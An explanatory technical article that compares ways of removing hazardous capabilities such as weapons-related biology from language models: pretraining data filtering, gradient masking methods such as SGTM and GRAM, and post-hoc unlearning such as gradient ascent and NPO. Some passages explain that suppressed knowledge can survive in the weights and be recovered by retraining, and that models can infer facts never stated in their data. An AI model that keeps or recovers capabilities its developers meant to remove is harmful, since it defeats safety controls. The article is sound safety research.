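# Removing capabilities from language models: gradient masking during training compared with unlearning afterwards

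## What it means to remove a capability

A large language model is a program that continues text. It learns most of what it knows from a body of writing too large for any developer to read beforehand. Some of this knowledge is dual-use. The virology behind a vaccine overlaps with the virology behind a biological weapon, and understanding software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. A developer may therefore want a model that performs well on everything except one chosen subject. Because of privacy and copyright law, developers may also want to remove a model's knowledge of particular people or works.

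Several methods aim to produce a model without an unwanted capability. They differ in when the developer intervenes and, more importantly, in whether they remove the underlying knowledge or only hide it. It is hard to tell which has happened, and the reason depends on how a model stores what it learns.

### How training stores knowledge

A model consists of numbers called parameters, or weights. Small research models have tens or hundreds of millions of them, and commercial models have many billions. Training adjusts these numbers in a cycle that repeats thousands of times. The training program first splits a batch of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, the program uses the current parameters to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then checks which token came next and computes the loss, a measure of prediction error. The usual loss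 is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

A backward pass through the same calculation yields the gradient. It contains one number per parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. An optimizer then shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the update is

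new θ = old θ − η · ∇L

where θ stands for the parameters, ∇L for the gradient of the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass a signal through a stack of similar blocks in order. Each block contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, so a name early in a sentence can influence a prediction near its end. The MLP processes each position separately. Its hidden units are called neurons, and each responds to some pattern in the MLP's input and adds something to its output. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, with 32 attention heads and 4,096 neurons in each block.

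Training does not reserve a place for each fact. A sentence about influenza changes parameters throughout the network, and a later sentence about cookery changes many of them again. To finish the first sentence, the model usually relies on many weights that also serve grammar, neighbouring parts of biology and much else. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, contrast this with a database, where an administrator can delete a record by its address. They see no clean way to find and remove one training example from a model's parameters. The training data can still be treated like a database, as long as the deletion happens before training.

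### Suppression and removal

Work on removing a capability starts by dividing text into a forget set, whose content the model should not know, and a retain set, on which it should still perform well. In their Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues used the biology articles, 3.7% of all tokens, as the forget set and everything else as the retain set. They scored medicine, chemistry and environmental science separately from history and culture, because a model that loses biology is likely to lose some knowledge of related fields too.

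The two terms come from research on privacy, where the forget set is part of the training data, such as one person's records. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) notes that work on capabilities uses them more loosely, for samples that illustrate an unwanted and a wanted ability. These samples need not come from the training data. A developer worried about weapons cares whether the model can help build one, regardless of which documents it learned from.

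Knowledge is suppressed when the model does not show it but the weights still hold it, and removed when the weights no longer hold it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, places a middle level, at which the knowledge is weaker but partly recoverable, between suppressed behaviour and what it calls true forgetting.

A low test score does not show whether a capability has been removed or only suppressed. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) demonstrates this with two small language models that were taught the birth cities of invented people, each chosen from a list of twelve. Kaleem then trained each model further to stop it from naming the right city for 48 of the people. The lower layers were frozen during this training, so whatever they had encoded about those 48 people remained unchanged. Kaleem also trained copies that never saw the facts about the 48. Blind guessing would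 give the right city about 8% of the time. The never-taught copies scored 2 to 6%, and the suppressed models scored no more than 15%. Person-by-person comparisons scored between 0.52 and 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 means no distinction, so the two kinds of model were almost impossible to tell apart, even though only the suppressed models still held the facts. The models were small and the facts artificial, but one such case is enough to show that a model's failure to give an answer does not establish that it lacks the knowledge.

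Testing a model's answers, however thoroughly, can miss a capability that remains in its weights. Lee and colleagues trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then fine-tuned the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small, chosen dataset.) Their outputs became almost identical. But when both models were then trained on Korean for 500 steps, the originally bilingual one learned it much faster, so something useful for Korean had survived in its weights without affecting its predictions. Studies that claim removal therefore commonly retrain the model on some of the missing material, or examine its internal signals, in addition to testing its answers.

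### Before, during or after training

The earliest way to intervene is to filter the forget set out of the data before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology related to weapons for models of 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They kept every document that contained fewer than two terms from a list of suspicious keywords, which was more than 91% of the main training corpus. The remaining documents could be sent to a small language model trained as a classifier or, for more caution, discarded outright. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation that training required.

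Computation is therefore a minor obstacle compared with labelling. According to Shilov and colleagues, that classifier reaches 44% precision at 98% recall, so it catches nearly all the hazardous documents, but more than half of those it flags are harmless. A stricter threshold would keep more of the harmless biology but also miss more of the hazardous documents. Filtering also requires the developer to choose the forget set before training, because changing it means a new training run.

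The developer can train the model on all the data and use gradient masking, which blocks or weakens the updates from forget data to most of the parameters. Knowledge from the forget data then collects in a small part of the network, which the developer deletes at the end of training. Gradient routing is the general framework for these methods.

Post-hoc unlearning starts with a model that has already learned the material. Most methods fine-tune it. One of the best known, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), corrupts the model's internal activations on the data to be forgotten. Model editing instead locates the weights that carry a fact or skill and changes only those. This approach has a practical advantage because it doesn't require repeating the original training or labeling the whole corpus. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, standard unlearning methods needed labels for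 less than 0.01% of the training data to suppress an ability almost completely.

### The model that never saw the data

A document that never enters training cannot shape the model's parameters, so there is nothing to suppress. Filtering with perfect labels is therefore the standard for judging every other method. Lee and colleagues call the resulting model an oracle. *Position* (2026), a paper about loose usage of the term "machine unlearning", proposes reserving the term for methods that aim at this model. On that view, making an answer less likely or training the model to refuse is a different operation with a different goal.

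By this yardstick, an unlearned model should still get some things right on the forget data. A model that was never trained on biology can still guess, can still process English, and will complete many sentences in a biology article correctly. If an unlearned model does much worse than this, the unlearning method has disrupted the model in some way beyond removing the capability.

Filtering is an imperfect standard because it removes documents, while the developer wants to remove knowledge, which a model can also infer from other documents. Bogen and colleagues put "gold standard" in quotation marks for this reason. They argue that a model may still produce something that looks like Spiderman even if the developer removes every copyrighted picture of him from the training data.

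*Connecting the Dots* (2024) gives the clearest demonstration that a model can infer a fact its training data never states. Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the distances between "City 50337" and various known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away, without ever naming the city. Afterwards the model could say that City 50337 was Paris and answer questions about its country and food, without seeing the distances again or reasoning in writing. A model might recover a hazardous fact from many harmless ones in the same way, though it is unclear how often this happens in practice. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models faced with complicated patterns, and the model already knew where Paris lies. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them, so the unreliability is little reassurance about stronger models.

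A filtered model can also get the missing knowledge from outside. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if the model had a search tool. Even perfect removal from the weights therefore limits only what the model can do without that outside information.

### Measuring what is gone and what is left

The basic measures are the losses on held-out text from the forget and retain sets. Removal succeeds when the forget loss is high and the retain loss is low. Both matter because damaging the whole model would also raise the forget loss.

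Raw losses are easy to misread. Deleting part of a network can drive the probability of a few relevant words to almost zero, which inflates the forget loss without much change in what the model knows. Shilov and colleagues correct for this by fitting a simple adjustment to the output scores before they measure the loss. They also point out that reducing the loss from 10 to 9 takes far less data and computation than reducing it from 3 to 2, so equal gaps in loss do not mean equal amounts of learning.

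Researchers therefore translate a loss into training effort. They take a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the data, and find out how much of its training would have sufficed to reach the loss in question. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call the result the compute ratio:

compute ratio = baseline compute needed to reach the tested model's loss ÷ baseline compute needed to reach the baseline's own final loss

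Suppose the baseline trains for 100,000 steps and finishes with a loss of 2.5 on biology, having passed 3.4 at step 5,000. If a model's biology loss after removal is 3.4, its ratio is 5,000 / 100,000, or 0.05, and its compute penalty is 1 − 0.05, or 95%. The developer wants this result on biology, because it means the model predicts biology text only as well as the baseline did after a twentieth of its training. On the retain set, the developer wants a ratio of 1 and a penalty of zero. The ratio there can exceed 1, because a filtered model that trains for as many steps as the baseline trains on retain data during the steps that the baseline used for the forget set.

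When the forget set resembles the rest of the data, the filtered model seldom comes close to the ideal ratio of zero on it. Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and left out, among others, those about a deadline. The filtered model still scored 0.65 on deadline stories, because most of what makes such a story predictable is the language it shares with all the others. A forget ratio therefore means little without the filtered model's ratio on the same data for comparison.

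The two main studies of gradient masking also derive their figures differently. Shilov and colleagues, whose method is called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), trained four baselines of 34 to 254 million parameters, each on an amount of text in proportion to its size, and fitted a curve of the form

loss = α · C^(−β)

where C is the total training computation and α and β are constants fitted to the results. This is a scaling law across model sizes. A penalty of 95% read from it refers to a smaller model that completed its training on a twentieth of the computation. The smallest of the four used roughly 2% of the computation of the largest, so a penalty of 99% already lies a little outside the range that they measured.

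Roland and colleagues used only one model size to evaluate their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). They recorded the baseline's loss about a hundred times during training and fitted a curve to those values, so their ratio of 0.05 refers to the full-size model at an early point in its training. A small model at the end of training and a large one near the start can reach the same loss with quite different amounts of compute, so subtracting a GRAM ratio from 1 does not give a number comparable to an SGTM penalty.

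Studies of post-hoc unlearning often use a test with right and wrong answers instead. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard one, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), together with RMU. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry according to *ICCU* (2026), a later unlearning paper. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The questions are a proxy because publishing dangerous ones would itself be hazardous. They cover knowledge that leads up to, borders on or forms part of hazardous knowledge, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. To Li and colleagues, a low score means the model probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a high score does not prove it dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the pieces. The inference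 from a low score assumes that the knowledge was removed, but suppressing it would produce the same score.

WMDP is also not useful for very small models. Shilov and colleagues judged their models too small to give meaningful results on it, so they measured losses instead. Roland and colleagues also relied on losses, with models of up to 5 billion parameters. Much of the evidence on gradient masking is therefore reported as loss or compute, while much of the evidence on fine-tuning is reported as the percentage of correct answers. These results can be compared directly only where one study applied both kinds of method to the same data.

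## How gradient masking confines knowledge to removable parameters

Gradient masking directs what a model learns from the forget set into parameters that the developer deletes after training. The remaining parameters must learn little from the forget set and must work without the deleted ones. Published methods differ in how strictly they shield the remaining parameters from the forget set and in how they prepare the model for the deletion.

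### A factor on every gradient

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, gave the general framework. It modifies backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in the backward pass. Backpropagation treats the model as a graph in which each node v computes a value and passes it to other nodes, the children of v. The last node is the loss L. To find how strongly the loss depends on v, the program takes each child u in turn, multiplies the effect of v on u by the effect of u on the loss, and adds up the products. Cloud and colleagues put one more factor into each product:

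D_i(v) = Σ α_i(v,u) · D_i(u) · ∂u/∂v, with D_i(L) = 1

The sum runs over all children u of v, and i is the number of the training example. D_i(v) is the routed derivative, which replaces the ordinary derivative of the loss with respect to v. D_i(u) is the same quantity for the child, which the program has already computed because it works backwards from the loss. ∂u/∂v is the ordinary rate at which u changes with v on this example. The new factor, α_i(v,u), is a number the developer chooses for this example and this connection.

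If every α is 1, the formula gives ordinary backpropagation. An α of 0 blocks the gradient along that connection, and a value between 0 and 1 weakens it. A negative value reverses the gradient, so the update makes the model's prediction worse. In principle a developer could choose a separate α for every connection and every example, but Cloud and colleagues masked only the activations of a few layers, mostly with zeros and ones, and chose the masks by broad category, such as forget or retain.

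The factor has no effect on the forward pass, in which the model still uses all its parameters. In PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, the change takes one line. If a is the output of a layer and m is its mask, the next layer receives

m · a + (1 − m) · detach(a)

Detach returns the same value as a, but the program treats it as a constant when computing gradients. The sum therefore equals a for any value of the mask. The gradient flows back through a as usual when m = 1 and stops there when m = 0. Any standard optimizer can use the resulting gradients.

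Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a small network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and redraws them from those numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the top 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to the bottom 16, and penalised large values to encourage specialisation. Then they trained a separate decoder on the bottom half alone. It redrew 5 to 9 well, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same image every time. Leaving 0 to 4 out of the training data would not have achieved this, because when they trained a network on only one of the two groups of digits, its 32 numbers still held enough information to redraw the other group with little error.

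Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters and reserved one position for "California" in the list of numbers passed between transformer blocks. Wherever "California" was the next token, they blocked the gradient to every other position in 13 of the 20 layers. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with the reserved position were forms of "California", followed by "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", although the researchers had routed only "California" there. Adding a number at that position also steered the model towards writing about California. Cloud and colleagues call the spread from labelled to related unlabelled material "absorption", and it is the main argument for masking over filtering when labels are incomplete.

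### Expand, Route, Ablate

To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues turned the framework into a recipe called Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA).

In the Expand step, the developer chooses target layers in an untrained model and adds neurons with random initial weights to them.

The Route step is the training run, in which the model learns to predict the next token on all the data. Retain text updates both the original and the extra neurons. On selected tokens in forget text, the developer lowers the learning rate of the original neurons in the target layers, sometimes below zero. The extra neurons keep learning at the normal rate, so they learn most of the knowledge in the forget text. A negative rate trains the original neurons to predict the forget text worse.

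In the Ablate step, the developer deletes the extra neurons, which returns the model to its original size. A very short round of fine-tuning on retain data then repairs some of the damage.

Cloud and colleagues developed ERA on a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, a tree or woodland, about a fifth of the data. They routed each token without regard to its neighbours. They were surprised that such a crude rule worked so well, and expected some subjects to require rules based on whole passages.

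The repair is necessary because the original and extra neurons make every prediction together during training, and the original ones come to depend on the extra ones. In a larger test, on a model of 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers reserved 80 existing neurons in each of the first eight layers for 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "PCR" and "vaccine". Zeroing these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the model at first lost at least as much of its general ability as of its virology. The researchers then trained it for 32 steps on ordinary text to recover some of its general ability.

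### One update on two paths

Forget data can also update the remaining parameters if the mask fails to block some of their gradients. A network with four weights is enough to show how.

Suppose a model sends an input of 1 through two paths and adds their results to get its output. The developer plans to keep one path and delete the other, called the forget path. Each path multiplies the input by a first weight and then by a second. All four weights start at 0.5, so each path gives 0.25 and the output is 0.5. The model then trains on a forget example with a target of 1. The loss is half the squared error, ½ · (0.5 − 1)² = 0.125, and the learning rate is 0.4.

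The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The derivative for each weight is this value times the other weight on the same path times the input, or −0.5 · 0.5 · 1 = −0.25. The update subtracts 0.4 times this derivative, so each weight rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If the developer now deletes the forget path, the kept path outputs 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.36, up from 0.25 before the update, so it has learned from the forget example.

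The developer could instead mask the activation gradient on the kept path, at the value between its two weights. The backward pass starts at the output and stops at this value, so the first weight stays at 0.5. The second weight lies between the mask and the output, so it still receives its gradient and rises to 0.6 as before. After the deletion, the kept path gives 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.30.

With a parameter mask, the program computes all four gradients normally, then sets the two kept weights' gradients to zero before the optimizer uses them. Both kept weights stay at 0.5, and the kept path still gives 0.25.

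| Mask on the kept path | First kept weight | Second kept weight | Output before deletion | Output after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Activation gradient | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Parameter gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.25 |

In a transformer, the down-projection corresponds to the second weight. Its weights carry the neurons' outputs back into the signal between blocks, and forget text can still update them when an activation mask is applied to the neurons.

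An activation mask also distorts what the removable parameters learn. If another weight, with a value of 1, feeds both paths and belongs to a removable neuron in an earlier layer, its derivative is the sum over both paths, −0.5 · (0.25 + 0.25) = −0.25. An activation mask on the kept path removes half of this, leaving −0.125. A parameter mask leaves the derivative at −0.25 because the gradient can still pass through the kept weights to the earlier neuron.

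### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues chose parameter masks for SGTM for both of these reasons. They also applied the masks in every layer, whereas the 2024 method let all data update the layers it did not target.

SGTM reserves some of the attention heads and MLP neurons in each block for the forget set. The removable parameters of a neuron are its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. For an attention head, they are the weights that read from the signal between blocks and those that write the result back. All other parameters stay, normally including the embeddings, which represent each token as a list of numbers. In the Wikipedia model, the removable part was one head and 64 neurons in each of the 16 blocks. Given the model's dimensions, this comes to about 4.2 million parameters, less than 2% of the total.

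SGTM sorts the training text into three groups. When a classifier labels a text as forget data with high confidence, the model makes its prediction with all its parameters. SGTM then zeroes the gradients of the parameters that will stay, so the text changes only the removable parameters.

When text is confidently labelled as retain data, the program sets the removable parameters to zero during the forward pass, and the model then makes its prediction using only its other parameters. The removable neurons and heads produce only zeros, so they don't learn from this text.

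The model trains on the remaining, unlabelled text in the ordinary way, with every parameter active and trainable. This can be by far the largest group. In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues put a random tenth of the non-biology articles in the retain group and left the rest unlabelled.

After training, the developer sets the removable parameters to zero permanently. The model has already practised under this condition on the retain group.

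The four-weight network also shows why this practice helps. After the update with parameter masks, the forget path gives 0.36 and the kept path 0.25. Suppose the next retain example has the same input and target, much as texts on different subjects share the same grammar. With both paths active, the output is 0.61, which is 0.39 short of the target. An ordinary update then raises each kept weight to 0.578, and the kept path alone gives about 0.33. With the forget path switched off, the shortfall is 0.75, each kept weight rises to 0.65 and the kept path gives about 0.42. The kept path learns less when the forget path already supplies part of the answer, and deleting the forget path removes that part. For an unlabelled forget example, the smaller update to the kept path would be an advantage, since the developer wants that path to learn as little from the example as possible.

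Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found the same dependence in a transformer. They wanted to stop models from memorising repeated documents, and trained one on 100 children's stories, each repeated 128 times, mixed with 20,000 stories that appeared once. They divided the MLP neurons into memorization neurons, which only the repeated stories updated, and general neurons, which only the other stories updated. Even with every neuron in place, this model predicted new stories considerably worse than a normally trained one, partly because its general neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories. Removing the memorization neurons made its predictions worse still, and this additional damage grew as training went on.

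Ghosal and colleagues also proved a result for a simplified linear network. If the memorization neurons and the general neurons both take part in the forward pass, the output of the memorization neurons affects how the general neurons learn. Deleting the memorization neurons afterwards therefore doesn't produce the same model as training without the memorised example. The researchers concluded that strict gradient masking is impractical. Their experiment is evidence against using gradient masking alone, but it is weaker evidence against SGTM, which lets unlabelled text train the whole network and also trains the model with its removable part switched off.

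### Comparing the variants

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with other masking methods on the Wikipedia task. They plotted each model's loss on biology against its loss on other subjects throughout training, and considered a method better if its biology loss was higher at the same loss on other subjects. For reference, they used a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

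Gradient routing as Cloud and colleagues applied it in 2024 followed about the same curve as the weak filter but moved along it much more slowly. By the end of training, its losses on biology and on other subjects were about the same as the weakly filtered model's after 20% of training. Another variant, which switched off the kept parameters in the forward pass whenever the model trained on forget text, also followed the weak filter's curve more slowly than the filtered model, but the gap was smaller.

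The researchers then tested two looser versions of SGTM. One let forget text update the down-projections, and the other let it update all the attention heads as well. Both ended with a lower loss on non-biology text than full SGTM, but they gave a worse balance between forgetting and retaining than either filter, while full SGTM gave a better balance than both filters. This is consistent with the arithmetic of the two paths, where letting the forget example update the second weight stores some of it in the part that stays.

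How much worse the older method is remains less certain. Shilov and colleagues used the same setting, a single head and 64 neurons per block, for every variant it applied to. Cloud and colleagues had warned that gradient routing is sensitive to the choice of data, region and mask weights, so a version tuned for this task might have come closer to the newer method. But Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler worked on both papers, so the team testing the older method included people who knew it.

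Full SGTM has a drawback if the developer also wants to use the model before the deletion, for example to offer biology capabilities to vetted researchers. The small removable part has to learn biology almost alone, and it learns poorly, leaving the model with an 85% compute penalty on biology before the deletion. Shilov and colleagues reduced this to 30% by enlarging the removable part to 256 neurons per block and letting forget text update the down-projections and the embeddings. With these changes, the penalty after deletion was 88%, so deleting the removable part still removed most of the knowledge.

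### One module for each domain

Roland and colleagues designed GRAM for developers who want to use one training run to offer different capabilities to different users. For example, a hospital might receive a model with virology capabilities but no cybersecurity capabilities, and a security company might receive the reverse.

GRAM keeps the MLP in each transformer block as a core and adds a small MLP, called a module, for each restricted domain. The core and the active modules receive the same input, and the block adds their results:

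h_out = Σ m_i · E_i(h_in)

Here h_in is the input and h_out is the output. E_1 is the core MLP, and E_2 onwards are the modules. Each m_i is a switch set to 0 or 1, and m_1 is always 1 because the core is always active. In the main experiment, the core had 6,400 neurons per block and each of the four modules had 640. The modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the Lisp programming language, which stood for specialised or proprietary code. The core parameters also include everything else in the model, such as the attention heads and embeddings.

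This resembles a mixture of experts, a common design in which a model contains several MLPs and a learned router selects a few of them for each token. GRAM has no learned router. Instead, the label of the training data determines which module is active during training, and the developer chooses the modules for each deployment. With four modules, the developer can choose from 16 combinations.

Three settings control the training. The researchers tested the first two on a small model trained on children's stories, where four story topics stood in for restricted domains. They reported the results as compute ratios, with an ordinary model scoring 1.

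When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module are both active. The module always learns from the text, but the core learns from it only with a certain probability, which Roland and colleagues call the auxiliary spread. A higher probability lets the core improve from restricted data but also leaves more restricted knowledge in it. When the researchers raised the probability from 0 to 1, the ratio on core data rose from 0.90 to 0.97, and the ratio on restricted topics with their modules on rose from 0.88 to 1.04. With the modules off, the ratio on restricted topics rose from 0.69 to 0.89, although the developer wants it to be low.

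The core always trains on ordinary text, and sometimes a randomly chosen module is switched on and trains with it. The probability of this is called core robustness. Without this joint training, a module can interfere with the core on ordinary text. At a probability of 0, the ratio on ordinary text was 0.98 with all modules off but only 0.87 with one on. Between 0.4 and 0.8, both figures were about 0.93. At 1, the core had become dependent on the modules, and its ratio without them fell to 0.79. A higher probability also made the modules less specialised. The ratio on restricted topics with their module on fell from 1.05 to 0.92 as the probability rose from 0 to 1.

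The auxiliary factor sets how often training draws on a restricted domain relative to its share of the data. A small domain may need more repetition before its module becomes competent. Because the total computation stays the same, these extra passes replace training on core data.

Roland and colleagues recommend moderate values. In their main experiment, the core learned from half of the restricted batches, and a module joined in on a fifth of the core batches. GRAM therefore reduces the amount of restricted knowledge the core learns but does not eliminate it. The module probably limits this learning because it is present whenever the core processes restricted text and learns from all of that text, which leaves less for the core to learn. If a batch has no label, the core and all the modules are active and learn from it.

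The optimizer affects how well this separation works. The widely used optimizer AdamW keeps a running average of past gradients, so a parameter can keep changing even when its latest gradient is zero. Roland and colleagues gave the core and each module a separate optimizer, a practice they took from Shilov and colleagues, and ran only the optimizers of the parts that were supposed to learn.

Large training runs also add up the gradients of several small batches before each update. If these batches come from different domains, a module's total can include gradients from text it should not learn. To prevent this, the researchers used detached copies of the module's parameters when processing such text. The output stays the same and the gradient still reaches the layers below, but the module's own parameters receive none of it.

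With this safeguard, each update could mix text from several domains instead of only one. In a single test on a model with 200 million parameters, mixing raised GRAM's ratio on restricted domains from 0.75 to 1.11 with their modules on, and barely changed the ratio with the modules off. An ordinary model also improved on those domains, from 0.76 to 1, so much of the gain probably came from the better mixture of text. Most of the larger runs did not yet use mixing, so the researchers compensated by showing the model the restricted domains three or four times as often.

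The training rule seems to matter more than the kind of module. GRAM performed about the same when Roland and colleagues replaced the small MLPs with low-rank adapters, a more compact form of added weights.

### DEMix and memorization sinks

Gururangan and colleagues introduced DEMix in 2021, before gradient routing. It also assigns parts of the network to domains, replacing each MLP with a set of equally large experts, one per domain. Only the expert for the current text's domain is active. All domains share the attention heads, but there is no core MLP. The developer removes a domain by switching off its expert.

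The separation is clean, but each expert has to learn for itself everything that an MLP contributes, including basic grammar, which is difficult for a domain with little text. On the children's stories, Roland and colleagues measured a compute ratio of only 0.18 for DEMix on the restricted topics that it was supposed to keep. They attribute this to the lack of a shared core. That explains the low score on small domains well, but DEMix also scored just 0.25 on the core data, which covered 44 of the 48 topics, so something else in the set-up may have held it back. The separation is also a disadvantage when labels are missing, because unlabelled forget text goes to the retain expert and the forget expert isn't active to absorb any of it.

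Ghosal and colleagues developed memorization sinks as an alternative after their trouble with strict masking. They want the model to learn from a repeated document without being able to recite it, which is a narrower aim than removing a subject. In each MLP, 70% of the neurons are shared, meaning they are active for all text and learn from all of it. The other 30% form a pool of sinks. Each document has an identifier that determines which sinks are active when the model trains on it. In the main experiment, 30% of the pool was active at a time. After training, the developer removes the whole pool.

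The method depends on how memorisation behaves during training, because no gradient mask protects the shared neurons. General patterns occur in many documents, so training keeps reinforcing them in the shared neurons. A document's exact wording occurs only in that document, so training on other text tends to overwrite it there. The document's sinks are off for much of that other text, so they retain the wording better and leave less for the shared neurons to relearn when the document comes round again. The changing selection of sinks also makes the shared neurons less likely to depend on any particular ones.

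Ghosal and colleagues tested this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and on new ones, and the models still performed about as well on new stories as after ordinary training. A good deal of memorisation therefore remained in the shared neurons. The method requires the developer to recognise copies of the same document. In a smaller experiment, it still worked when 10% of the repetitions had the wrong identifier, but became much less effective at 50%.

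Ghosal and colleagues suggest that topic labels could replace document identifiers, which would let the method remove subjects. This may not work as well, because knowledge of biology recurs across thousands of articles, and shared neurons tend to learn and keep such recurring patterns. Shilov and colleagues say that the loosened version of SGTM, which leaves attention heads and down-projections open, closely resembles memorization sinks. That version did worse than filtering on biology.

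The same three researchers returned to the problem in 2026 with *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. Roland and colleagues describe its method as using sparse masks to place many individual facts in parameters that a developer can remove later. GRAM instead separates a few broad domains and limits how often their data updates the core. The 2026 method does not limit updates to the shared parameters in this way, and the researchers tested it at only one model size, so it is unclear how its separation would change in larger models.

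## Unlearning by fine-tuning a finished model

A developer has to plan gradient masking before training begins, but can fine-tune a finished model, even after discovering years later what it has learned. Supporters of fine-tuning argue mainly that retraining is impractical. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) says that retraining a large language model without the forget set takes too much computation, so developers need approximate methods. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) adds that European and Californian privacy law lets people request the deletion of their data, and a developer can hardly repeat the whole training run for each request. Li and colleagues set out to remove a whole field of hazardous knowledge using a limited sample of texts, without training on any of the WMDP questions, so that a developer would not have to find every document that taught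 the model something dangerous.

Nearly all these methods minimise a sum of two terms:

objective = forget term + α · retain term

The forget term changes the model's behaviour on the forget set. The retain term, weighted by α, limits the damage elsewhere. It is usually either the ordinary loss on the retain set or a measure of how far the model has drifted from the original on that set. The methods differ mostly in the forget term.

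### Gradient ascent

The simplest forget term is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed:

L_GA = E_forget[ log π_θ(y | x) ]

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with parameters θ assigns to the text y after the prompt x, and E_forget is the average over the forget set. Minimising this quantity makes the forget text less and less probable. The original training lowered the loss on these examples, so raising it should roughly undo what the model learned from them.

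Gradient ascent has no end point, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. Its updates also get stronger as the model forgets. If p is the probability of the correct token, the derivative of log p with respect to the model's score for that token is 1 − p. This derivative shrinks as p approaches 1 in ordinary training, but grows towards its maximum of 1 as gradient ascent drives p towards 0. Examples the model has already forgotten therefore keep changing its parameters at nearly full strength, and the model uses those parameters for everything else it does.

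Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent on TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a set of 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They taught a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model about all the authors, then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the authors are invented, the model can't know them from its original training, and a comparison model that has learned only about the other authors takes little compute to train. Under gradient ascent, the model's general ability soon fell to zero and its answers turned into gibberish, a failure the paper calls catastrophic collapse. Even with only 1% of the authors to forget, the model came closest to the comparison model at the sixth update and then moved away from it. Stopping early would help, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern a developer could use to decide when to stop.

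Gradient difference, or GradDiff, combines gradient ascent with the ordinary loss on the retain set. It did not solve the problem in the 1% test, where it also peaked at the sixth update and then declined. Even so, *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) counts gradient ascent among the most widely adopted unlearning methods.

How much damage unlearning does also depends on the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) applied three standard algorithms, including a weighted form of gradient ascent with a retain term, to six models that differed in how much their representations of forget and retain data overlapped. Unlearning did more collateral damage in models with more overlap. Gradient masking is meant to reduce this overlap during training, whereas a developer who fine-tunes a finished model starts with whatever overlap it already has.

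### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO) as a replacement for gradient ascent. They adapted it from a method that trains chatbots on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO has no preferred answer and treats the forget text as the rejected one:

L_NPO = (2/β) · E_forget[ log(1 + r^β) ], with r = π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

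The denominator π_ref is the probability that the original model gives to the same text, and β is a positive constant. At the start r is 1. As the text becomes less probable, r approaches 0 and so does the loss, which cannot fall any further. The gradient for each example is the gradient from gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

W = 2r^β / (r^β + 1)

Suppose the original model gives a one-token answer a probability of 0.8. The table shows how strongly each method pushes down that token's score as its probability p falls. The strength is 1 − p for gradient ascent and W · (1 − p) for NPO.

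| Current probability | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 1 | NPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.68 |

With β = 1, NPO almost stops lowering the answer's probability once it has dropped to 0.01. With a small β, NPO behaves much like gradient ascent, and Zhang and colleagues proved that the two coincide as β approaches 0. They also proved that, for a simple logistic classifier, the parameters' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of updates under gradient ascent. Under NPO, it grows only in proportion to the logarithm of that number, so the parameters keep moving but much more slowly.

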